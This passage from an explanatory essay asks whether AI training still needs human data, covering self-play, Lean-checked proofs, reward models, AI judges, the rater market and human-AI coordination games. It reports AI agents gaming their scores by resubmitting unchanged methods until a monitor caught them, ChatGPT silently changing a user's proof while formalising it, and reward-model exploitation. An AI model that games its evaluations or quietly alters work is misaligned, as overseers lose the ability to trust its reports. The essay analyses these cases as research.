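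| Absolute Zero | Running the program | Pretraining text, Python and the puzzle types |
| R-Zero | The most common answer | Pretraining text and instructions |
| SPICE | An answer taken from a document | Pretraining text and the documents |

The 2026 successors extend self-play to longer and more open-ended tasks. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) trains agents to use simulated software, sometimes across several apps, without tasks, demonstrations or rewards written by people. A program checks the state of the software after the agent finishes. People still had to build the apps, though, and the agent starts from a pretrained model. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the roles of question writer and solver. *G-Zero* (2026) covers writing tasks with no fixed answer and states that robust filtering remains essential to prevent collapse.

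### When a model reviews its own code

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, tested what happens when the filtering is poor. They put four code models through five rounds of training on programs the models had written. They selected 5,000 programs for each round by accepting everything, using a check that doesn't depend on the model, or letting the model select the quarter of its programs that it rated best.

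These are the percentages of tasks the models solved at the first attempt on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. For the reviewed versions, the table uses the outside check and the form of self-review that ended with the highest score:

| Model | At the start | No review | Outside check | Self-review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
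| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every version ended far below its starting point. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs outside verification, but on this test self-review did better than outside verification for three of the four models. On another set of problems, MBPP+, training without any review beat both for two models.

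The outside checks were very weak. One tested whether a program compiled, and the other limited length and repetition. Nothing in the loop tested whether a program did what the task required, as Python's results did in *Absolute Zero*. For the Qwen model, the compile check raised the share of accepted programs that ran, from 33% to 90%, yet the model still got worse at solving problems. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a weak check isn't enough, but much poorer evidence about outside checks in general.

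Its theory makes a better case against self-review. A filter that passes right and wrong answers equally often doesn't improve the data, so a model that gives everything it writes the same rating can't improve its data by filtering it. In the clearest case, the model's ratings of its own code went up while the code got worse. A Python test can't drift like this because it doesn't change when the model does.

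### New ability or better use of old ability?

Training with good checks clearly raises scores. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model anything new or makes it more reliable at things it could already do after pretraining. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem that a model solves in a share q of its attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

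In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared trained models with the pretrained "base" models they started from. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), training often improved the score for one attempt, but with many attempts per problem, the trained models could not solve a wider range of problems than the base models, and sometimes solved a narrower one.

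A made-up test with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves one of them in 30% of attempts and the other in 2%. Training raises the first figure to 90%, but the rare approach that solved the second problem disappears. The average scores would be:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | Over 99% | 50% |

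A user who wants one good answer should choose the trained model, although it has lost an ability that the base model had.

However, a high pass@k doesn't always mean that a model can solve a problem. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. A base model that gets an answer right once in 1,000 attempts may just have been lucky. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds a related weakness in training, which is that rewarding correct answers doesn't ensure that the written reasoning supports the answer, or that the answer depends on the reasoning.

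One reply to Yue and colleagues is that ordinary training neglects the hardest problems, where new ability would have to appear, because models fail every attempt and so get no signal to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* claims that controlling the order and difficulty of the problems can get models past this limit. It proposes a fair test of whether models can solve problems they previously couldn't, given the same large number of attempts.

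*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models gain new abilities by getting better at simple steps and then combining them. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the base model gets each one right 20% of the time. It solves the whole problem in 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, of attempts, so even with 256 attempts it has only about an 8% chance of solving it at least once. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of attempts.

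Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined, since every step was already present in the base model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) takes a middle position, crediting the training in its subtitle with "a few decisions the base model would not make".

If the sceptics are right that training on checkable tasks only brings out what pretraining put there, human text matters more to capable AI, which supports premise 1. But it doesn't support premise 3, because that text is an existing archive that the base model has already been trained on. The limit set by pretraining could also move. A developer who can check answers with little compute can run a base model a million times on a hard problem, keep the one solution that works, and train the next model on it. The next model then starts with a solution that was not in any human text.

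### Mathematics that a machine can check

Mathematics offers AI the best chance of learning advanced skills from checkable tasks instead of human examples. Mathematicians can write a proof in the programming language Lean in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used the results of Lean's checks as rewards. In 2024, together with a program for geometry, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

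By 2026 AI systems had moved on to open research problems. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and said a model had generated the arguments behind the results. People helped write the papers and put the proofs into Lean. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent mathematical papers without properly citing them. If so, the model benefited from recent human work, as the modest claim predicts.

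On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026) reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, or about one family for every 11 problems. Most took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time on average.

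About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Human readers had to check the rest, and problems appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one had a sign error and the other two relied on that one. It also revised 14 more. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven of them noteworthy, and only one had been checked in Lean.

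Late in November, most of the collection still lacked independent confirmation. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected the majority to prove correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model had failed to solve. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had come up with some of the questions itself, because those questions were very specialised or contradicted what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond when asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model can find open research problems as well as work on them.

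Even a proof that Lean accepts can mislead, because it may not follow the argument it was meant to formalize. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and produced a proof that Lean accepted. Lean had confirmed the statement, which is true, but had not checked the user's argument.

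They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous result, its September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs.

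This kind of mismatch matters less for training than for readers. Lean accepts only valid proofs of the statement it receives, so the reward is right even if the accompanying paper is wrong. The danger is that the statement itself may be flawed. Any claim about all even primes greater than 2 is true, for example, because there are none. If a developer makes a similar mistake when translating a famous conjecture into Lean, the model can earn its reward with a worthless proof. A person or another system has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

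On 26 October, OpenAI announced three further results. It released proofs that would settle the Kakeya conjecture, about rotating a thin needle in a small space, and refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. It also claimed that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but five physicists are to examine the 1,147-page proof before publication. Until outsiders have examined these proofs, they are weak evidence of what AI can do.

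OpenAI's model learned from human mathematics at some stage, and outsiders can't tell how much of its skill came from human proofs and how much from automatic checks. But if even a modest share of the results holds up, a system trained on existing mathematics can add to it, and the next model can train on those additions.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, generalised this idea in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that learning from human data is approaching its limits in mathematics, coding and science because models have already trained on much of the best data, and new theorems and inventions lie outside what people know. They conclude that AI agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

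One of their examples is AlphaProof, which they say started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated about 100 million more, or 1,000 for each human one, by working with a proof checker.

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn continuously over months or years, instead of in short conversations with nothing carried over between them. Rewards would come from measurements in the world. An agent that helps someone get fit could use their resting heart rate, and one that designs materials could use the strength of the samples. A rater who compares two recipes by reading them can only reward the one that looks better on paper. Such ratings can't lead an AI to a dish that no rater expected to like, whereas someone who eats the dish can report how it tastes.

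The cake example also shows that an AI learning from experience may still learn from people. Under the essay's proposal, users can choose an agent's goals and report how they feel. The proposal therefore weakens the case that AI needs human data to become skilled, but data about people remains as important as before.

Developers have built parts of this programme. OpenAI reported in July 2025 that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, an OpenAI researcher said the same reinforcement learning system had helped train ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and a model that came second in a programming contest after coding for almost ten hours. *Explorer-Zero* goes further by having its agents also learn from tasks that no person wrote.

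But *Explorer-Zero* resets its software between attempts, as players reset a board between games. Group-relative scoring needs these resets because it compares several attempts at the same task. A hospital or a market can't be reset, so an agent learning in one for several years would get only one attempt at each situation. These systems are therefore closer to AlphaGo Zero than to the lifelong learners in the essay.

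### Where cheap checks are missing

Even in mathematics, automatic checks cover only part of the work, because most mathematicians write their proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers a model's attempts at ten research problems, notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao doubted that developers could train models on long Olympiad proofs, because "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." A month later OpenAI announced its gold-medal score, based on proofs graded by three former medallists. Human grading was evidently less of an obstacle to training than Tao had thought, although OpenAI kept its method secret.

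Developers can avoid the graders by requiring proofs in Lean, but this makes the task harder, because a model might find the right idea and still fail to formalise every detail. Epoch AI required Lean proofs for a benchmark of 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem, and lists the extra burden as one of the benchmark's limitations.

A proof checker can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving. Lean would accept proofs of a million true statements about sums of large numbers as readily as a proof of the Kakeya conjecture. Buzzard judged seven of 30 manuscripts noteworthy based on what matters to number theorists, and verifying the proofs wouldn't have changed that judgment.

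Software tests are easy to run but often incomplete. If the tests for a program try only the inputs 2, 3 and 5, a model can pass by storing three answers, and training will reward it for doing so. Better tests would catch this, but someone has to think of what the program should do in unusual cases. When a customer asks for a "simple" booking page, the customer may be the only one who knows what "simple" means.

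Some results are easy to measure but take years to arrive. If a model designed eight treatments for a chronic disease, and each needed a five-year trial with 300 patients, collecting one reward for each treatment would take 2,400 patients and five years. Laboratory tests and simulations are quicker, but they train the model to do well in the laboratory or the simulation, which may not help patients.

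Much everyday writing has no measure of quality that everybody would accept, not even a slow one. A program can count the words in a condolence letter and check the spelling of the dead man's name, but it can't check whether the letter will comfort his widow.

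## Can AI judgments replace human feedback?

Developers train models on tasks like writing condolence letters by asking people which of two answers is better. These judgments have shaped much of how chatbots behave, and developers have spent years trying to get the same training signal with fewer people or none.

### From choices to scores

Developers turn these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. In the reward model, only the gap between two scores matters:

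| Score gap | Chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Developers fit the reward model by lowering the loss −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. A choice assigned a probability of 73% adds 0.31 to the loss, and one assigned 27% adds 1.31. Choices the model predicts wrongly therefore change it the most.

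When developers train the language model (the policy, at this stage) on these scores, they also penalise it for moving far from where it started. Training maximises

average score − β·KL(new policy‖old policy),

where KL measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the old policy wrote two letters equally often, and the first now scores one point higher. With β = 1, the new policy writes the first letter 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, it writes the first letter about 22,000 times as often as the second. If the reward model's one-point preference was a mistake, the policy now makes that mistake nearly every time.

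### Why ratings go out of date

A reward model only imitates its raters' judgments, and optimising hard for its scores favours answers that it overrates. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an impressive but invented quotation that raters would reject but the reward model scores above everything else. A developer who picks the top-scoring answer out of 10 gets one with an invented quotation about 1% of the time. This rises to 63% with 1,000 answers and over 99% with 5,000, although the reward model hasn't changed.

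Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect at OpenAI in 2022. Asking people would have been too expensive, so they let a large reward model play the part of the human raters. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the researchers then optimised answers against the smaller ones. When they picked the best of n answers, the large model's score roughly followed

d·(a − b·d),

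where d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, and a and b are constants. This score rises until d reaches a/(2b) and then falls, even though the small model's score keeps rising. With more comparisons or a larger reward model, the researchers could optimise further before the fall began.

The policy also moves away from the answers people rated. If the old model's longer letters were usually more thoughtful, the reward model may have learned to reward length. That did no harm while letters ran to one page, but the new policy may write four-page letters, and no rater has compared letters that long.

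When Meta trained Llama 2-Chat in 2023, it collected human comparisons in weekly batches, using answers from its newest models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, put the total at over 1.4 million. Old ratings couldn't have replaced these comparisons, so Meta needed a continuing supply of new ones. However, the developer needs sound judgments of the new answers. Whether those judgments have to come from people is a separate question, and several substitutes are already in use.

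### Written principles

In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human ratings of harmlessness with a short list of written principles, a method they called Constitutional AI. In its first stage, the model answers a provocative request, uses one of the principles to criticise its answer, and rewrites it. Developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.

In the second stage, the model writes two answers to each request. A feedback model judges them by a principle and gives the probability that each is better. Those probabilities replace human raters' choices when developers train the reward model. AI produced about 183,000 comparisons for harmlessness, while people still provided about 135,000 for helpfulness.

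Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google later compared AI and human feedback directly. On a summarising task, human evaluators preferred the model trained on AI feedback to a model trained on neither 71% of the time, and they preferred the model trained on human feedback 73% of the time. When they compared the two feedback-trained models with each other, they split evenly. In a test of harmlessness, 88% of answers from the model trained on AI feedback were harmless, compared with 76% from the model trained on human feedback.

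People were still the final judges in that experiment. The feedback model had also learned what a good summary looks like from human writing and, probably, from earlier human ratings. But these were already part of the stock of human data, which was enough to replace new ratings in training for these tasks. A written principle is harder to apply when people disagree about what it means. "Choose the less harmful answer" doesn't specify how frank a chatbot should be with someone who asks about the risks of a drug they're already taking, and someone has to decide that before a model can apply the principle.

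### Rubrics

With a rubric, experts settle more of these questions in advance. They list what a good answer to a particular request must contain and assign points to each item, and a model checks answers against the list.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a large example. Its 262 physicians wrote over 48,000 distinct criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Criteria carry positive or negative points, and an answer's score is

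points earned / highest possible points.

Suppose someone writes that their father has chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, gives 4 for asking about his medicines, and subtracts 3 for a long list of unlikely causes. An answer that tells them to call an ambulance but includes the list and doesn't ask about medicines gets 7 of 14 points. No physician has to read this answer, or any other answer to the same message, for it to be scored.

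Developers can also use such scores as training rewards. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI had models write the rubrics too. Training on these scores worked better than training on a single overall score from a model judge. The rubrics were better when the model writing them could see a reference answer, so expert knowledge still enters the process, but at an earlier point.

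Rubrics extend automatic checking to fields that have no proof checker, but a model trained on them can exploit anything they leave out. If no item penalises false reassurance, an answer can earn every point for content and still leave the reader dangerously complacent. The physicians then have to add the missing item, but only once.

### Model judges and human raters

Developers often skip the rubric and ask a model which answer is better. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) describes model judges and synthetic data as standard building blocks for frontier models, and lists the reliability of self-generated judgments as an open problem.

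AI judges do better on some tasks than on others. On HealthBench, OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with physicians at deciding whether an answer met a given criterion, and the model did better than the average physician in five of seven subject areas. GDPval, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations that OpenAI released in September 2025, was a harder test, in which experts judged finished work such as reports and spreadsheets. An automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI decided that the grader wasn't reliable enough to replace the experts.

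The five-point difference probably understates the gap, because the experts' own mistakes affect both numbers. Suppose every comparison has one right answer and everyone errs independently. If an expert is right with probability a and the grader with probability g, then

agreement between experts = a² + (1 − a)²,
agreement between expert and grader = a·g + (1 − a)(1 − g).

For 71% and 66%, this gives a ≈ 82% and g ≈ 75%. Real comparisons are messier because some pairs are ties and some disagreements are matters of taste. Even so, the experts are well short of perfect, so a judge doesn't have to be perfect to be as useful as a real rater.

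Systematic errors are more worrying than random ones. If each rating has a random error with variance v and a constant bias B, the average of N ratings has an expected squared error of

v/N + B².

Collecting a million automatic ratings makes random error negligible but doesn't reduce bias, and model judges have several known biases. They may favour whichever answer comes first, which developers can correct by running each comparison in both orders. They also often favour longer answers and tend to favour their own style. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues observed in 2023 that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than human raters did, although they didn't have enough data to be sure of the cause.

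An AI judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. In 2025, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues separated justified preference from bias by using questions in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming that had known answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers mostly when those answers were correct. But when a strong model had got the question wrong, it was especially likely to prefer its own answer anyway. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this problem. Also in 2025, Dawei Li and colleagues reported that a judge favours models trained on its own output. This can mislead a developer who uses one model both to write the training data and to grade the result.

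Human raters have biases too. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. Chatbots flatter users partly because they learn this preference accurately. Combining human and AI raters can therefore work better than using either alone. Lester James Miranda and colleagues (2025) built a system that sends some comparisons to people and the rest to a model. Reward models trained on the mixture scored 7% to 13% higher on a standard test than those trained on only one kind of feedback. Human feedback helped most on requests of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern.

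### How many people does a standard need?

People can still be part of the process when AI replaces most human ratings. A handful of people can write the principles or the rubric that a model applies millions of times. Even in 2022, OpenAI used only about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

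Checking a model judge takes few people as well. If n human verdicts show that the judge is right in a share p of cases, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 90% and n = 400, this is 1.5 percentage points. The total number of automatic ratings doesn't appear in the formula, so a random sample of 400 human verdicts is as informative about a billion ratings as about 10,000. The developer can also use the sample to correct the judge. If the judge accepts 80% of all answers, but people accept six percentage points fewer in the sample, the best estimate of the share people would accept overall is 74%.

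Rare failures need far more checking. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers, someone has to read about 30,000 answers. Optimisation also changes a model's answers, so last year's audit doesn't cover this year's model. A small flow of human judgment may therefore remain useful for a long time. But a few hundred people could supply it, so this need wouldn't tie AI to humanity as a whole.

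### The market for expert judgment

Developers are spending much more on people's work, which they would have stopped paying for if model judges were good enough for everything. The table's figures come from The Information for Mercor (*Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*) and Handshake (*Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*); Moreau (2026) for Surge AI (*Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*); Forbes for Scale AI; Inc. Russia, which relays TechCrunch, for micro1; and IBTimes Australia for Innodata (*Innodata (INOD) Stock Surges 25% on Massive AI Data Wins*, 2026).

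| Company | Revenue | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mercor | $614 million, gross | First half of 2026 |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion | 2025 |
| Scale AI | Just under $1 billion | 2025 |
| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion, gross | Annual rate in 2026, AI training only |
| micro1 | $500 million, gross | Annual rate in August 2026 |
| Innodata | $90 million | First quarter of 2026 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because gross revenue includes money a company passes on to its contractors, and an annual rate scales up revenue from a recent month or quarter to a full year. Still, revenue has clearly grown. Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, had an annual rate of at most $10 million a year before its latest figure, and $550 million in January. Mercor's annual rate passed $2 billion in June, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (Riley,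 2026), and Sacra estimates that it reached $3 billion by the end of October.

The work has become more specialised. The Information describes lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates grading models' answers. Contractors on an OpenAI project wrote tasks based on their real jobs in fields from animal husbandry to aviation, according to Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT on everything* (2026). One contractor said they all knew they were "basically training AI to replace us".

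Pay varies widely. Chen and colleagues paid their AI safety researchers $150 an hour. Anthropic told AFP that it requires data labellers to be paid at least $16 an hour. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* found advertisements from the platform Outlier that offered British workers less than the minimum wage of £12.21 an hour.

Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the demand will last. He writes that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models grow more capable, because no model inherently contains knowledge of how a particular company does its work. He was announcing a $750 million funding round, so he had a financial interest in making that claim. He also writes of more than five million experts "getting paid" to train models. According to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*,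 Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $410 million for the first half of 2026. That averages $82 each for five million people, so most of them can have done little or no paid work.

About 91% of Mercor's revenue in that half-year came from companies that build foundation models, which is good evidence that they find expert judgment useful, but not that they will always need it. Once an expert has written a rubric or a practice task, it can be reused. Micro1 already sells some datasets to several customers and has begun to generate descriptions of videos without human involvement. Scale AI has shifted its investment from labelling toward building AI applications for large organisations. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which had recreated hundreds of business programs for AI agents to practise on. 茄子 reports that some researchers think such environments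 could replace human feedback for certain tasks.

Rising revenue could mean that AI depends on people more, or that developers are paying to automate one occupation after another. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, each with work that nobody has yet tested models on. That would keep experts busy for years, but the list is finite unless the work keeps changing.

### Raters who use chatbots

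Developers can't be sure that the people they pay are doing the work themselves. Some low-paid workers are hired to produce human conversation by chatting with a model but have another chatbot write their side, according to New Scientist reporting relayed in Planet Earth and Beyond's *"AI Inbreeding" Is Making An Already Bad Problem Even Worse*. One worker, "Alice", used ChatGPT and felt no guilt, reasoning that companies that want quality data should offer "quality contracts".

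Online workers have handed paid tasks to AI before. Equity Mates' *the people paid to train ai are outsourcing their work to ai* reports that the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology gave writing work to 44 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and estimated that AI had done 33% to 46% of it. That was a small group doing one easily automated task, so the figure is weak evidence of how much a lawyer grading contracts in 2026 relies on AI.

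Ratings by chatbot would also distort the comparisons between human and AI judges. Suppose a model judge agrees with real human raters 70% of the time, but 40% of the supposedly human ratings are copies of that same model's verdicts. The measured agreement is

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 100% = 82%.

The AI judge would seem ready to replace human raters because it had already taken over some of their work. A developer who wants human judgments then also has to pay to supervise the raters, which makes AI judgments even more attractive.

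### Choosing what to research

Raters judge answers, but AI research also involves deciding which problems to work on, which ideas to test and which results to believe. Chen and colleagues tested how much of this work AI agents can do. Their agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to rid small open-weight models of ten faults, such as deceiving users or agreeing with whatever the user believes. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them out, training for about 30 minutes per attempt.

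Each attempt got a score on several tests of the fault. For one test, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new result − old result) / (perfect result − old result).

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. Human researchers chose the tests and this scoring rule, and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

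For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on proposals for the same tests. Their proposals covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If all 150 had been equally good, random noise alone would have put the top score more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average.

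The study also includes a more convincing comparison, between 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. All the agents had read the same survey of published research, so they still relied on existing human ideas, but giving them a new one had no measurable benefit.

The agents' approach also needed little data. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours devising extra training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and its best solution used about 2,400 examples from templates and public datasets. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the early version had already received some training of this kind, and the audit covered only those faults.

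The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Reward models have the same weakness, since their scores can also be exploited under heavy optimization. Chen and colleagues found the cheating with a monitor that scanned every attempt, including the agents' written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed whatever the monitor flagged. The researchers expect the agents to struggle with faults that nobody has written a test for, because there would be no score to improve.

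Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks in which neither people nor agents can reliably recognise a mistake. Automated research could then produce a convincing safety case that contains a systematic error, even if no agent were trying to sabotage the work. Adding human reviewers wouldn't necessarily help, because they can't reliably recognise the mistakes either. Human judgment may therefore be hard to replace on these tasks, but it may also be a weak safeguard.

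OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people at the company still set research priorities, decide which ideas and results to pursue, and choose whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. By mid-August, its research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. In the preceding six months, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

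OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck in research. If agents did 90% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their current speed, research would go only ten times faster. This makes the last human tasks very valuable, but it gives developers a strong incentive to automate them. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

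People also keep some of these decisions for reasons other than skill. OpenAI wants its automated researcher to work under human supervision because the company doesn't yet know how to make full self-improvement safe. That gives people a reason to stay in charge of AI, but it doesn't make the AI need them. A system that had escaped supervision wouldn't need anyone to approve its plans in order to keep improving itself.

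Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, claim that people make AI research better. In their December 2025 position paper, they argue for "co-improvement", in which people and AI systems choose problems, design experiments and analyse errors together. They expect this to be safer than building AI that improves itself alone, and also faster, because people and AI are currently good at different things. As evidence, they point to earlier breakthroughs in which human researchers combined new data with new methods, such as the ImageNet picture collection with the AlexNet neural network. But people made those breakthroughs when no machine could have, and the paper has no experiment comparing mixed teams with AI agents working alone. Weston and Foerster want people to remain a necessary part of all decision-making, but they also expect AI to surpass humans "in all task metrics" in the long run. After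 that point, AI research would have to be deliberately designed to include people, because their skill would no longer guarantee them a role.

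## What can AI learn only from people?

Automatic checks and AI judges can replace people when an answer can be checked against something else, as when a proof checker confirms a theorem. But some facts are about people themselves. No program can work out from first principles whether a woman in Porto wants her kitchen painted green. She may not have decided yet, and may change her mind next week.

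Premise 3, that only living people can meet AI's need for human data, is most plausible for facts about people, such as what they want now, how their language and conventions change, and what they did recently in a particular town. Know-how that workers have never written down may belong here too, though it's mostly about machines rather than people. Games provide the clearest experiments, because researchers can measure how well a program plays separately from how well it plays with people.

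### Good players and good partners

Suppose two machines have ten signals for ten meanings. They can pair the signals with the meanings in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, and every code works equally well. Through self-play, the machines will settle on one code, but it's very unlikely to be the one a particular group of people uses. More practice makes the machines quicker with their own code but doesn't bring it closer to the human one.

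*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Programs trained together had learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a convention no human partner would immediately understand.

In a cooperative game, a partner's unexpected move can hurt both players, whereas an opponent's mistakes in Go can only help the program. In one of Carroll and colleagues' small examples, a program chooses a path that would earn a reward of 8 if the person made the choice it planned for. The person chooses differently, and both get 1.

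The researchers tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and deliver it for 20 points. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a model to imitate the players. One agent then practised with this model, while others practised only with copies of themselves or with a group of similar agents.

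Sixty people recruited online each played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and stood waiting there while its human partner filled the bottom one. In another, it moved as if everyone would walk around in the same direction, and it kept bumping into people until they gave way.

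The advantage was smaller with real people than with simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues suspected this was because people had learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. They also considered that the imitation might have helped because it was erratic, which would prepare the agent for more situations whether or not it resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, but suggested training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens, which might force it to develop more general habits through self-play.

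### Diplomacy with and without human games

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. The "no-press" version allows no discussion, so players have to form alliances through their moves. One player's support for another's attack counts only if the two orders match exactly.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without any human games. In a two-player version, it beat top human players, with an average score of 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. In the full game, the researchers put one agent among six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games, and a score of 14.3%, or one-seventh, means equal performance:

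| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |

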